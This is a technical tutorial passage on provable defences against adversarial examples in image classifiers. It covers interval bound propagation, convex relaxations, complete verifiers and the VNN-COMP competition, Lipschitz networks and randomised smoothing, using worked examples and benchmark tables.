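Using more steps in the training attack does not always prevent the problem either. Croce and Hein trained a network for ℓ1 at radius 12 using ten steps of SLIDE. For about 4,000 batches it resisted both SLIDE and their stronger attack. Then its accuracy under the stronger attack fell almost to zero, though it still resisted SLIDE. They suspect that SLIDE exposes the network to too little of the set because it changes the same number of pixel values at every step. Changing five times as many values per step prevented the collapse, but the network reached only about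 50% robust accuracy. Training on the same set with ten steps of their own attack, which varies the number of values changed during the attack, produced the 60.3% in the table above.

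## Provable defences that bound every image in the set

Even a long PGD attack can miss an adversarial image. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 starting points failed to make a small network misclassify it, but an exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network labelled "two". Provable defences instead use a lower bound on the margin over the whole set. They differ in how close this bound is to the true minimum and how long it takes to compute.

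A very small network is enough to compare them by hand. It has two pixel values, x1 and x2, and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2)

margin = h2 − h1 − 0.2

ReLU, a common nonlinear step in image classifiers, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For the clean image x = (0.5, 0.2), h1 is 0.3, h2 is 1.2 and the margin is 0.7, so the classifier is correct. The attacker can change each pixel value by up to ε.

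### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, starts with a range for each pixel value and works out a range for every unit in the network, one layer at a time. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, it is convenient to describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. The new centres and radii are

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The second formula is the dual-norm calculation for linear scores again. If every input has radius ε, a unit with weights w gets radius ε‖w‖₁. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the program only has to apply it to the two ends of each range.

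The first hidden unit has weights 1 and −1, so at ε = 0.1 its range before ReLU has centre 0.3 and radius 0.2, and runs from 0.1 to 0.5. The table gives the other ranges and the same calculation for ε = 0.2.

| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| 2·x1 + x2 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| h1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
| h2 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| Interval bound on the margin | 0.2 | −0.3 |
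| True minimum of the margin | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The interval bound on the margin is the lowest h2 minus the highest h1 minus 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is positive, so the input is certified. At ε = 0.2 it is 0.6 − 0.7 − 0.2 = −0.3, so the method does not certify the input.

The network is in fact robust at ε = 0.2. The lowest h2 occurs when x1 is 0.3 and the highest h1 when x1 is 0.7, and no image has both values. IBP doesn't account for this because it keeps a separate range for each unit, even though all the units depend on the same pixels. In a deep network this happens at every layer, so the ranges can become far too wide.

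Gowal and colleagues avoid some of the loss at the last layer by bounding the difference between two class scores directly, instead of bounding each score and then subtracting. Suppose the correct class had the score 2·h2 and the other class had h2 + h1 + 0.2, which would leave the margin the same as before. At ε = 0.1, the first score could be as low as 1.8 and the second as high as 2.2, so separate bounds would give a lower bound of −0.4 on the margin. Subtracting the formulas first cancels one h2 and restores the bound of 0.2.

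The threat model affects IBP only by setting the starting ranges. For an ℓ∞ ball, these are x_i − ε to x_i + ε, and a program can clip them to the valid pixel range. For another norm ball, it can use the dual norm to compute the ranges after the first linear layer and then continue as usual. Enclosing the ball in a box first would make the bounds far too loose, because even the smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 lets every pixel value change by 0.5 at the same time.

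### Turning the bound into a training loss

The ranges at the last layer also give a loss to train on. Gowal and colleagues take the lowest score in the true class's range and the highest score in every other class's range, then compute the cross-entropy of these scores. No image in the set can have a higher loss, so a value below 0.69, the threshold given earlier for a correct answer, proves that the network classifies every image in the set correctly.

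PGD training reduces a lower bound on the maximum loss over S(x), whereas IBP training reduces a guaranteed upper bound on it.

Early in training, the upper bound on the loss is so high that the network learns little from it. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly to the target, a schedule they found necessary. They also include the ordinary loss on clean images, which has all of the weight at the start and half at the end. They sometimes train with a larger ε than they test with, because this made the certificates generalise better to new images.

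IBP is fast because computing its bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD. A later version of Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes.

Training changes the network so that IBP can certify more images despite its crude bounds. Gowal and colleagues checked this by running an exact solver on their trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval bounds alone certified 31.56% of test images and the solver certified 32.04%, compared with a previous best of 21.78%. The difference between the two methods was larger at 2/255, where interval bounds certified 44.12% and the solver certified 50.02%.

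### The convex relaxation of Wong and Kolter

Wong and Kolter's 2017 method tracks how the hidden units depend on the same pixels. If the network had only linear layers, minimising the margin over an ℓ∞ ball would be a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. ReLU is the only obstacle, so they relax only that step.

Suppose that the input ẑ to a ReLU always lies between l and u. If l is positive, the ReLU changes nothing. If u is negative, its output is always zero. Both cases are already linear. The difficulty arises when the range includes zero, because the graph of the output z then has a bend. Wong and Kolter replace the bent line with the triangle around it:

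z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l).

The triangle contains every output the ReLU can produce and some it cannot. The minimum over this larger set is therefore a lower bound on the true minimum.

In the small network at ε = 0.2, only h1 needs a triangle, with l = −0.1 and u = 0.7. The margin falls as h1 rises, so the worst case lies on the upper edge of the triangle, where h1 = 0.875(x1 − x2) + 0.0875. Substituting this into the margin gives

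margin ≥ 1.125·x1 + 1.875·x2 − 0.2875.

The right-hand side is a linear score that equals 0.65 at the clean image. The attacker can lower it by at most ε‖w‖₁ = 0.2 × (1.125 + 1.875) = 0.6. The bound is therefore 0.05, which certifies the input that IBP could not. The bound is still below the true minimum of 0.1 because the upper edge of the triangle allows a larger h1 than the network can produce.

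Wong and Kolter's general bound has the same form. It starts with a linear score at the clean image, subtracts ε times the dual norm of that score's weights, and subtracts a penalty for each ReLU whose range includes zero. For an ℓ2 ball, ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w‖₁.

The norm and the radius also determine l and u, and therefore which units need a triangle. In an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.2, x1 − x2 stays between 0.02 and 0.58, so both ReLUs are linear throughout the ball. The bound is therefore exact, at 0.7 − 0.2 × √5, or about 0.25.

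Solving a linear programme for every image and every wrong class would take too long. Wong and Kolter instead use the dual problem, a related optimisation problem in which every permitted solution gives a lower bound on the linear programme's minimum. They found that one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces a good dual solution. They obtain l and u in the same way, working from the first layer to the last. Every step is differentiable, so they can train on the resulting bound as Gowal and colleagues train on theirs.

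Calculating l and u takes roughly one pass for every input value, plus one for every hidden unit whose range includes zero. Their MNIST classifier took about five hours to train, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training, and they considered training on ImageNet infeasible.

The method's best-known result is Wong and Kolter's proof that no attack within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 could push that classifier's error on the MNIST test set above 5.82%. Its error was 1.80% on clean images and 4.11% under PGD. A network with ordinary training had an error of 1.07% on clean images and 81.68% under PGD, and the method could not certify a single image for it. The only earlier guarantee available for comparison was an error of at most 35%. Within a year, Gowal and colleagues used IBP to lower the proven bound from 5.82% to 2.23%.

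### What a complete verifier adds

IBP and the convex relaxation are incomplete, because a negative bound does not show whether any image in the set changes the output. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that no image in the set changes the output or finds one that does.

The small network at ε = 0.25 needs such a verifier. The pixel range limits x1 to between 0.25 and 0.75, and x2 to between 0 and 0.45. IBP gives a bound of −0.45 and the convex relaxation gives −0.06, so neither certifies the input. A complete verifier can split the problem at the bend in h1:

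- If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and the margin is x1 + 2·x2 − 0.2. Its minimum is 0.05, at the point (0.25, 0).
- If x1 ≤ x2, then h1 = 0 and the margin is 2·x1 + x2 − 0.2. Its minimum is 0.55, at the point (0.25, 0.25).

Both minima are positive, so the network is robust on this set.

Without the pixel range, x2 could fall to −0.05. The margin at (0.25, −0.05) is −0.05. A complete verifier would correctly return this point as a counterexample, even though no image file can hold a negative pixel value. The network, the clean image and the radius are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends only on whether the threat model includes the pixel range.

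Each ReLU whose range includes zero can double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce about 10^15. Modern verifiers therefore use branch and bound. They compute a bound that is quick to compute for each case, discard the case if the bound is positive, and split it further if not. Some images still take far too long to verify. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that verification is NP-complete, so no one knows a method that is fast in every case. When a verifier runs out of time, researchers count the image as uncertified, so certified accuracy also depends on the time limit.

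Networks trained with PGD are especially hard to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained one for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 that classified 73.55% of clean images correctly and 41.99% under AutoAttack. They ran a leading complete verifier on the first ten test images for up to 1,000 seconds each, and it certified none. Ten images are too few to conclude that certified accuracy is exactly zero, but the result shows why most work on certificates also changes how the network is trained.

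### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

Most leading methods now combine IBP with PGD. MTL-IBP, one of the most successful, minimises a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss at an image found by PGD. SABR applies IBP only to a small box around such an image, inside the full perturbation set. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, uses a teacher network already trained with PGD. A new network is trained to give adversarial images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the corresponding clean images, while an IBP loss keeps the new network easy to verify.

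None of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss over S(x), because each replaces part or all of the IBP bound over the full set with something weaker. The certificates remain valid because a verifier checks the finished network on all of S(x). A provable defence can therefore approximate the set during training, but it needs the set's exact definition for the proof.

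The table gives results for a seven-layer convolutional network, the usual test case in this field. The first three rows come from Melis and colleagues, who took the first two from an earlier benchmark. The last row comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Standard accuracy is accuracy on clean images, and all figures are percentages.

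| Training method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP, earlier benchmark | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 networks | 83.54 | 66.04 | 57.19 | 35.49 |

Certified accuracy at 2/255 has risen by 16 percentage points since Gowal and colleagues reported 50.02% in 2018. At 8/255 it has risen by less than four points, and the newer methods are barely better than IBP alone. One network, whose architecture lets its scores change only slowly as the image changes, reaches 40.39% at 8/255 but is well behind at 2/255.

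Networks with certificates also have much lower standard accuracy. At 8/255, the best network in the table misclassifies about 43% of clean images, compared with 26% for the PGD-trained network that Melis and colleagues could not verify.

IBP gives loose bounds but works best for training. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the loss, which tighter relaxations make less continuous and harder to minimise. This can outweigh the benefit of a more accurate bound.

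### Objections to how these methods are compared

Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparisons like the one in the table can mislead. Each method has settings that trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy, but papers usually report one combination per method. A new method can then look better only because its authors chose a different point on the trade-off or tuned it more carefully than the other methods.

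To avoid this, they ran three automated searches for each method, each trying 100 combinations of settings. They then compared the methods by their Pareto fronts. A Pareto front contains the combinations for which no other combination does better on one kind of accuracy without doing worse on the other.

The searches improved on nearly all published results. At a radius of 2/255, they raised the standard accuracy of CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method, by almost six percentage points over the best published results. At 8/255, all four methods tested, including plain IBP, contributed to the joint front. The paper concludes that progress at this radius has stalled.

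The two MTL-IBP rows in the table support their objection. At 2/255, AD-CERT beats the MTL-IBP version from the earlier benchmark, but the newer MTL-IBP networks beat AD-CERT on both standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, AD-CERT has slightly higher certified accuracy and the newer MTL-IBP network has higher standard accuracy, so neither is better overall.

They also object to the common practice of choosing settings by test-set results. They followed it in their main experiments so that others could compare results, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using a fifth of the training images for validation. The resulting fronts were worse throughout, so published figures probably overstate how well these networks would do on new images, although part of the gap could come from training on fewer images.

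The verifier's time limit can also distort comparisons. Ladner and colleagues tested a wider version of the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, and its certified accuracy was 60.28%, compared with 66.04% for the narrower one. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of test images for the wider network and 6.58% for the narrower one. Robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the narrower one, so we can't tell which is more robust.

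Each of these verification runs allowed 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues found that 100 seconds would have given the same Pareto fronts on CIFAR-10. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit would have cut total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend training networks that are quick to verify, instead of raising the time limit to certify a few more images.

### VNN-COMP and the set as a file

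VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. Each problem consists of a network, a time limit and a specification in a language called VNN-LIB. The specification describes what a counterexample would look like. For the small network at ε = 0.2, it would contain these conditions:

0.3 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.7, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4, margin ≤ 0.

The verifier returns "unsat" if no point meets all the conditions, which proves that the network is robust on the set. Otherwise it returns "sat" and must supply a point that meets them. For a CIFAR-10 image and an ℓ∞ ball, the specification gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the 3,072 input values, and requires at least one of the nine wrong classes to score at least as high as the true class. These limits are the verifier's only description of the set, so if the person writing the file forgets the pixel range, the verifier will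 solve the problem for a different set.

The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, and verifiers differed slightly in what they accepted. It also could not express linear constraints that combine several variables. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows linear and nonlinear constraints, so it can describe many sets besides boxes.

The 2026 organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier rules allowed counterexamples to break the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem, because a network can be robust on the stated set but not on a slightly larger one. One verifier could then prove robustness while another returned a counterexample, and the rules could count both as correct.

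This can happen in the small network. At ε = 0.299 with the pixel range enforced, its lowest margin is 0.001, at the point (0.201, 0). If the rules let x1 overshoot its limit by 0.002, the margin falls to −0.001 and the verdict changes.

Counterexamples must now satisfy the input limits exactly. The organisers still allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs, because rounding can make the same network's scores differ slightly between software. A counterexample that needs this tolerance earns full points but does not count against a verifier that reported a proof.

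Thirteen verifiers took part in the 2026 competition, and α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also won the year before. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came a close second in 2026. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on seven sets of image-classification problems.

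| Networks and images | Problems | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Certified training, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Fully connected networks, MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
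| VGG-16, ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Many of these problems were chosen for their difficulty, so the figures are not certified accuracies. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems exclude images that a simple bound could already certify. The certified-training problems use the MTL-IBP networks described above and their TinyImageNet counterparts, and 18 of the 60 were chosen because α,β-CROWN had failed to solve them in a run of 1,000 seconds.

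How hard a problem is to verify depends on the size of the set as well as the size of the network. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, far more than any other network in the table, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems. The attacker may change only a single pixel in some of these problems and all 150,528 pixel values in others. The transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 1/255, and α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the problems undecided.

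A verifier can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers can penalise a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample. A verifier named ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems in the transformer set, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The set's creators had removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that it may not expose false proofs. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems.

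Even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs with verifiers' "unsat" answers.

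## Provable defences that return a safe radius

The provable defences described so far try to prove that the classifier labels every image in a fixed set correctly. Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing instead take an image and return a certified radius R, a distance within which the classifier's output cannot change. A complete verifier could also find such a distance by trying one radius after another, but each trial can take minutes, whereas a Lipschitz network needs a single forward pass.

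Both methods need a metric, which is a rule for measuring the distance between two images, but neither needs a radius in advance. The metric determines the shape of the certified set, which is a ball around the image whose size depends on the image and the classifier.

### The Lipschitz constant and the certified radius

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. For a classifier f that outputs a list of scores, with ℓ2 distance on both sides, this means

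‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖₂ for all x and x′.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey of ten years of work on such networks, give the certified radius that follows. The margin here is the highest score minus the second highest, because nobody knows the true class when the network is in use. The difference between two scores is a linear function of the scores with weights 1 and −1. Those weights have ℓ2 length √2, so the dual-norm formula limits the fall in the margin to √2 times the distance that the scores move. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the scores move by at most L·r and the margin falls by at most √2·L·r. The output therefore cannot change while r is below

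R = margin / (√2·L).

For a margin of 1.8, the certified radius is 1.27 with L = 1 but only 0.06 with L = 20.

Finding a good value for L is difficult. A matrix can stretch a vector by at most its spectral norm (its largest singular value), and ReLU never increases distances. The product of all the layers' spectral norms is therefore a valid L for the whole network, but it is often far too large.

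The small network from the previous section shows how the loss arises. Its two scores are h2 and h1 + 0.2, and its first layer can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 2.30. The clean image (0.5, 0.2) has a margin of 0.7, so R = 0.7/(√2 × 2.30), or about 0.215. The margin first reaches zero at a distance of 0.313, or 0.361 if the attacker must stay within the pixel range. The formula gives a smaller radius because it assumes that the direction the layer stretches most also lowers the margin fastest.

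In a deep network such losses multiply. If the estimate were 1.5 times too high at each of 20 layers, L would be over 3,000 times too high. Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, usually with orthogonal weight matrices, which leave the length of a vector unchanged. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this:

- A penalty in the training loss pushes the weights towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it.
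- A formula converts unrestricted parameters into weights that satisfy the constraint.
- A special optimiser starts from orthogonal matrices and takes only steps that keep them orthogonal.

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply parts of the input together. According to Brau and colleagues, no one has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

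### Why the margin must come from training

Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the certified radius stays the same. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) make this point in *LiST* about temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's scores so that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A larger certified radius requires a larger margin relative to L.

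Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but an attacker can reduce it to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 for the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34. A 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to the margin would also produce valid certificates, but with radii close to zero.

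The usual remedy is to subtract an offset from the true class's score before computing the cross-entropy, so that the loss is low only when the true class's original score exceeds the others by more than the offset. A typical offset is √2·L·ε, where ε is the radius the designer hopes to certify. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, that is 0.20. Designers also divide the scores by a temperature, which Chiron and colleagues show is equivalent to changing L. They adjust L during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. A very low L prevents this because the scores change too slowly between images for the network to be confident about any of them.

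Training still uses a target radius, even though the certificate does not need one. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained separate ImageNet networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, with different settings. They trained each network for radii up to 1.5 times the one they would test.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with certificates by taking a vote over noisy copies of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that is now standard. Their program certifies an image as follows:

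1. Make 100 copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Run the original classifier on each copy and note the most common answer, say "cat".
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the classifier labels "cat".
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability that a noisy copy gets the label "cat". The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
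4. If p is above one half, return "cat" with the radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

A share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The noise is much larger, with a typical ℓ2 length on CIFAR-10 of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28.

The confidence bound makes the radius depend on the number of copies. If exactly 90% of 100,000 copies get the label "cat", p is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. With 90% of 1,000 copies, p is about 0.867 and the radius is 0.56. Even a unanimous vote certifies only a finite radius, about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies.

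The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with the vote. We know only that the original classifier labels a share p of the noise cloud around x "cat". Among all such classifiers, Cohen and colleagues ask which would lose the most votes when the attacker moves the image by δ. The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, at a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the cloud towards this boundary reduces the share of "cat" votes to

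Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹ and turns a number of standard deviations back into a share. In the example, the share falls from 90% to 61% when the image moves by 0.5, and reaches 50% at 0.64. Any other classifier with the same vote loses no more.

The guarantee is in ℓ2 because the density of Gaussian noise depends only on the straight-line distance from its centre. The overlap between the noise distributions around the original and perturbed images therefore depends only on the ℓ2 length of δ. Cohen and colleagues also proved that for every perturbation longer than the certified radius, some classifier with the same vote would change its output, so the vote alone cannot certify anything outside that ℓ2 ball.

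Changing the type of noise changes the set of perturbations that the guarantee covers, just as changing the norm does in a Lipschitz network. Earlier work used Laplace noise instead of Gaussian noise to obtain an ℓ1 guarantee. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalises the method so that the designer specifies the noise and a distance between probability distributions.

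Brau and colleagues show that the two methods are closely related. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each class's share of the vote gives a score with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, whatever the original classifier, so the difference between two classes' scores can change at a rate of at most 2/σ. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the difference is 2.56, and dividing it by 4 gives a safe radius of 0.64 again.

### The price of the noisy vote

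The theorem holds for any classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier does well on very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy copies of images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) found that certified accuracy drops sharply for classifiers trained only on clean images. The designer also has to choose σ before training. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so choosing σ is much like choosing a target radius.

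Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Lin and colleagues replace the noisy copies with one forward pass and an approximate formula for how noise affects the scores, then sample from the resulting distribution of class probabilities. This cuts the time by a factor of nearly ten on ordinary hardware and up to 494 on small devices. The confidence bound then applies to the approximate distribution, so the certificate is reliable only if the approximation is accurate.

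*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* openly weakens the guarantee. It replaces the certificate with a check calibrated so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass even though an attack has changed the output. Because this limit is an average, it guarantees nothing about any particular image. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, the check cuts forward passes per image from 2,000 to 51, including the vote that chooses the label. 56% of images pass the check, compared with 70% for full smoothing.

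Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, since about ten certificates could be wrong over 10,000 images. The amount of computation needed is the stronger objection, because lowering the chance of error barely changes the radius. With 90,000 "cat" votes out of 100,000, lowering that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628.

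The theorem also covers only the ideal vote, whereas a deployed system takes a finite vote. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can move an image almost to the edge of its certified ball, where the ideal vote may be nearly tied. The system will then often abstain, though the attacker has at most a small chance of making it give a wrong answer.

### What it costs to change the norm

A certified radius in one norm implies a certified radius in another, but often a much smaller one. Changing all d pixel values by ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. Here d is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images and 150,528 for ImageNet images at the usual 224 × 224 pixels.

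| Certified ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius, CIFAR-10 | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 0.09/255 |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| 1 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |

Stored pixel values change in steps of 1/255, so an ℓ∞ radius smaller than 1/255 covers no stored image except the original. By this measure, none of the three ℓ2 radii guarantees anything on ImageNet.

Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and about 12.2 on ImageNet. With 100,000 noisy copies of an image, smoothing could reach 12.2 only if the noise had a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, which is more than three times the whole pixel range and would leave few pictures recognisable.

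*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for converting a certified radius from one norm to another. Moving from an ℓp certificate to an ℓq one with q larger than p multiplies the radius by d^(1/q − 1/p), where d is the number of input dimensions. When q is smaller than p, the radius stays the same, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also guarantees an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, far below the customary ℓ1 radius of 12. The classifier may be more robust in the new norm than the converted radius implies, but the original certificate does not prove it.

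### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

Smoothing was the first certified defence to work on full-size ImageNet images. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of 500 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on clean images. At a radius of 1 they certified 37%, with 57% clean accuracy.

Lipschitz networks have taken longer to scale. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented in January 2026, uses an optimiser that keeps its matrices orthogonal. It also replaces convolutions with a simpler operation that preserves lengths exactly by shifting some of the channels by one position. The table gives their results for networks with 256 million parameters, or 512 million where they added training images generated by a diffusion model. The results are percentages of test images, and the radii are ℓ2 distances.

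| Dataset | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

On ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters reached 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. The network trained for a radius of 1 reached 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network that Hu and colleagues list and 37% for smoothing in 2019. The Lipschitz certificate takes one forward pass and has no chance of sampling error, but on large images it remains much weaker than the smoothing certificate.

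Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from training on generated images, though Brau and colleagues doubt that this can continue indefinitely. They cite Prach and Lampert, who measured that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the set again.

The radii in the table are ℓ2 distances, so they cannot be compared directly with the ℓ∞ radii of the previous section. After conversion, LipNeXt and the best MTL-IBP network are each ahead in the norm they were trained for. An ℓ2 radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at that level, while the MTL-IBP network, trained for ℓ∞, certified 66% at 2/255 without generated images. The MTL-IBP network's certificates guarantee an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, a small fraction of the smallest radius in the table.

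### What a certificate around a submitted image proves

Researchers compute certified accuracy on clean test images with known labels. A deployed system receives an unlabelled image that someone may already have altered, and it computes the certificate around that image.

Cullen and colleagues stress that such a certificate measures the distance to the nearest image with a different output, which may not be an adversarial example. If the submitted image is adversarial, that nearest image may be the clean original. A certificate therefore doesn't show that the image is clean or that the answer is right. They give the example of a classifier that outputs the same class everywhere, with a constant vote of 75%. With σ = 0.5, smoothing would certify a radius of 0.34 around every image, including those the classifier gets wrong. They also warn that an attacker who can see the radii learns where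 not to look for adversarial examples, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* explains that the certificate can still show that an attack did not change the classifier's output. Suppose the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the submitted image has a certified radius of 0.64. The clean image lies within 0.5 of the submitted one, so the classifier gives both the same output. That output can still be wrong, but only if the classifier would have been wrong on the clean image too.

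Cullen and colleagues accept this argument when the attacker is known to stay within the certified distance, but they are concerned that a deployed system may have no such assurance. The argument depends on comparing R with a limit on the attacker. If that limit were 0.8 in the example, the clean image could lie outside the certified ball. Someone using a method that returns its own radius must therefore still choose ε, but can do so later.

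The argument also relies on distance being the same in both directions: if the submitted image is within 0.5 of the clean one, the clean one is within 0.5 of the submitted one. Some perturbation sets lack this symmetry. Suppose an attacker can shine a light on a scene, raising each pixel value by up to 0.1, but cannot lower any. The clean image is then a darker version of the submitted one, so a certificate that covers only brighter versions does not cover it.

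For such attacks, the defender has to certify the inverse set, which contains every clean image from which the attacker could have produced the submitted one:

S⁻¹(x′) = { x : x′ is in S(x) }.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives an example from text, where defending against an attacker who can only insert words requires a certificate against deletions. For norm balls, whether or not they are limited to the valid pixel range, the inverse set (the inputs the attacker could have started from) is the same as the original set. If the attack is asymmetric, a defender who has specified only a radius cannot work out which images to certify.

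### When the computer's arithmetic breaks the proof

The theorems behind certificates assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round most real numbers. The code that computes a certificate can also contain bugs. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier for Lipschitz networks and proved its code correct. In the process they found exploitable flaws in the original code of GloRo, an earlier method of this kind. One manipulated model had certificates at a radius of 1.58 for 98.42% of MNIST test images, even though attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

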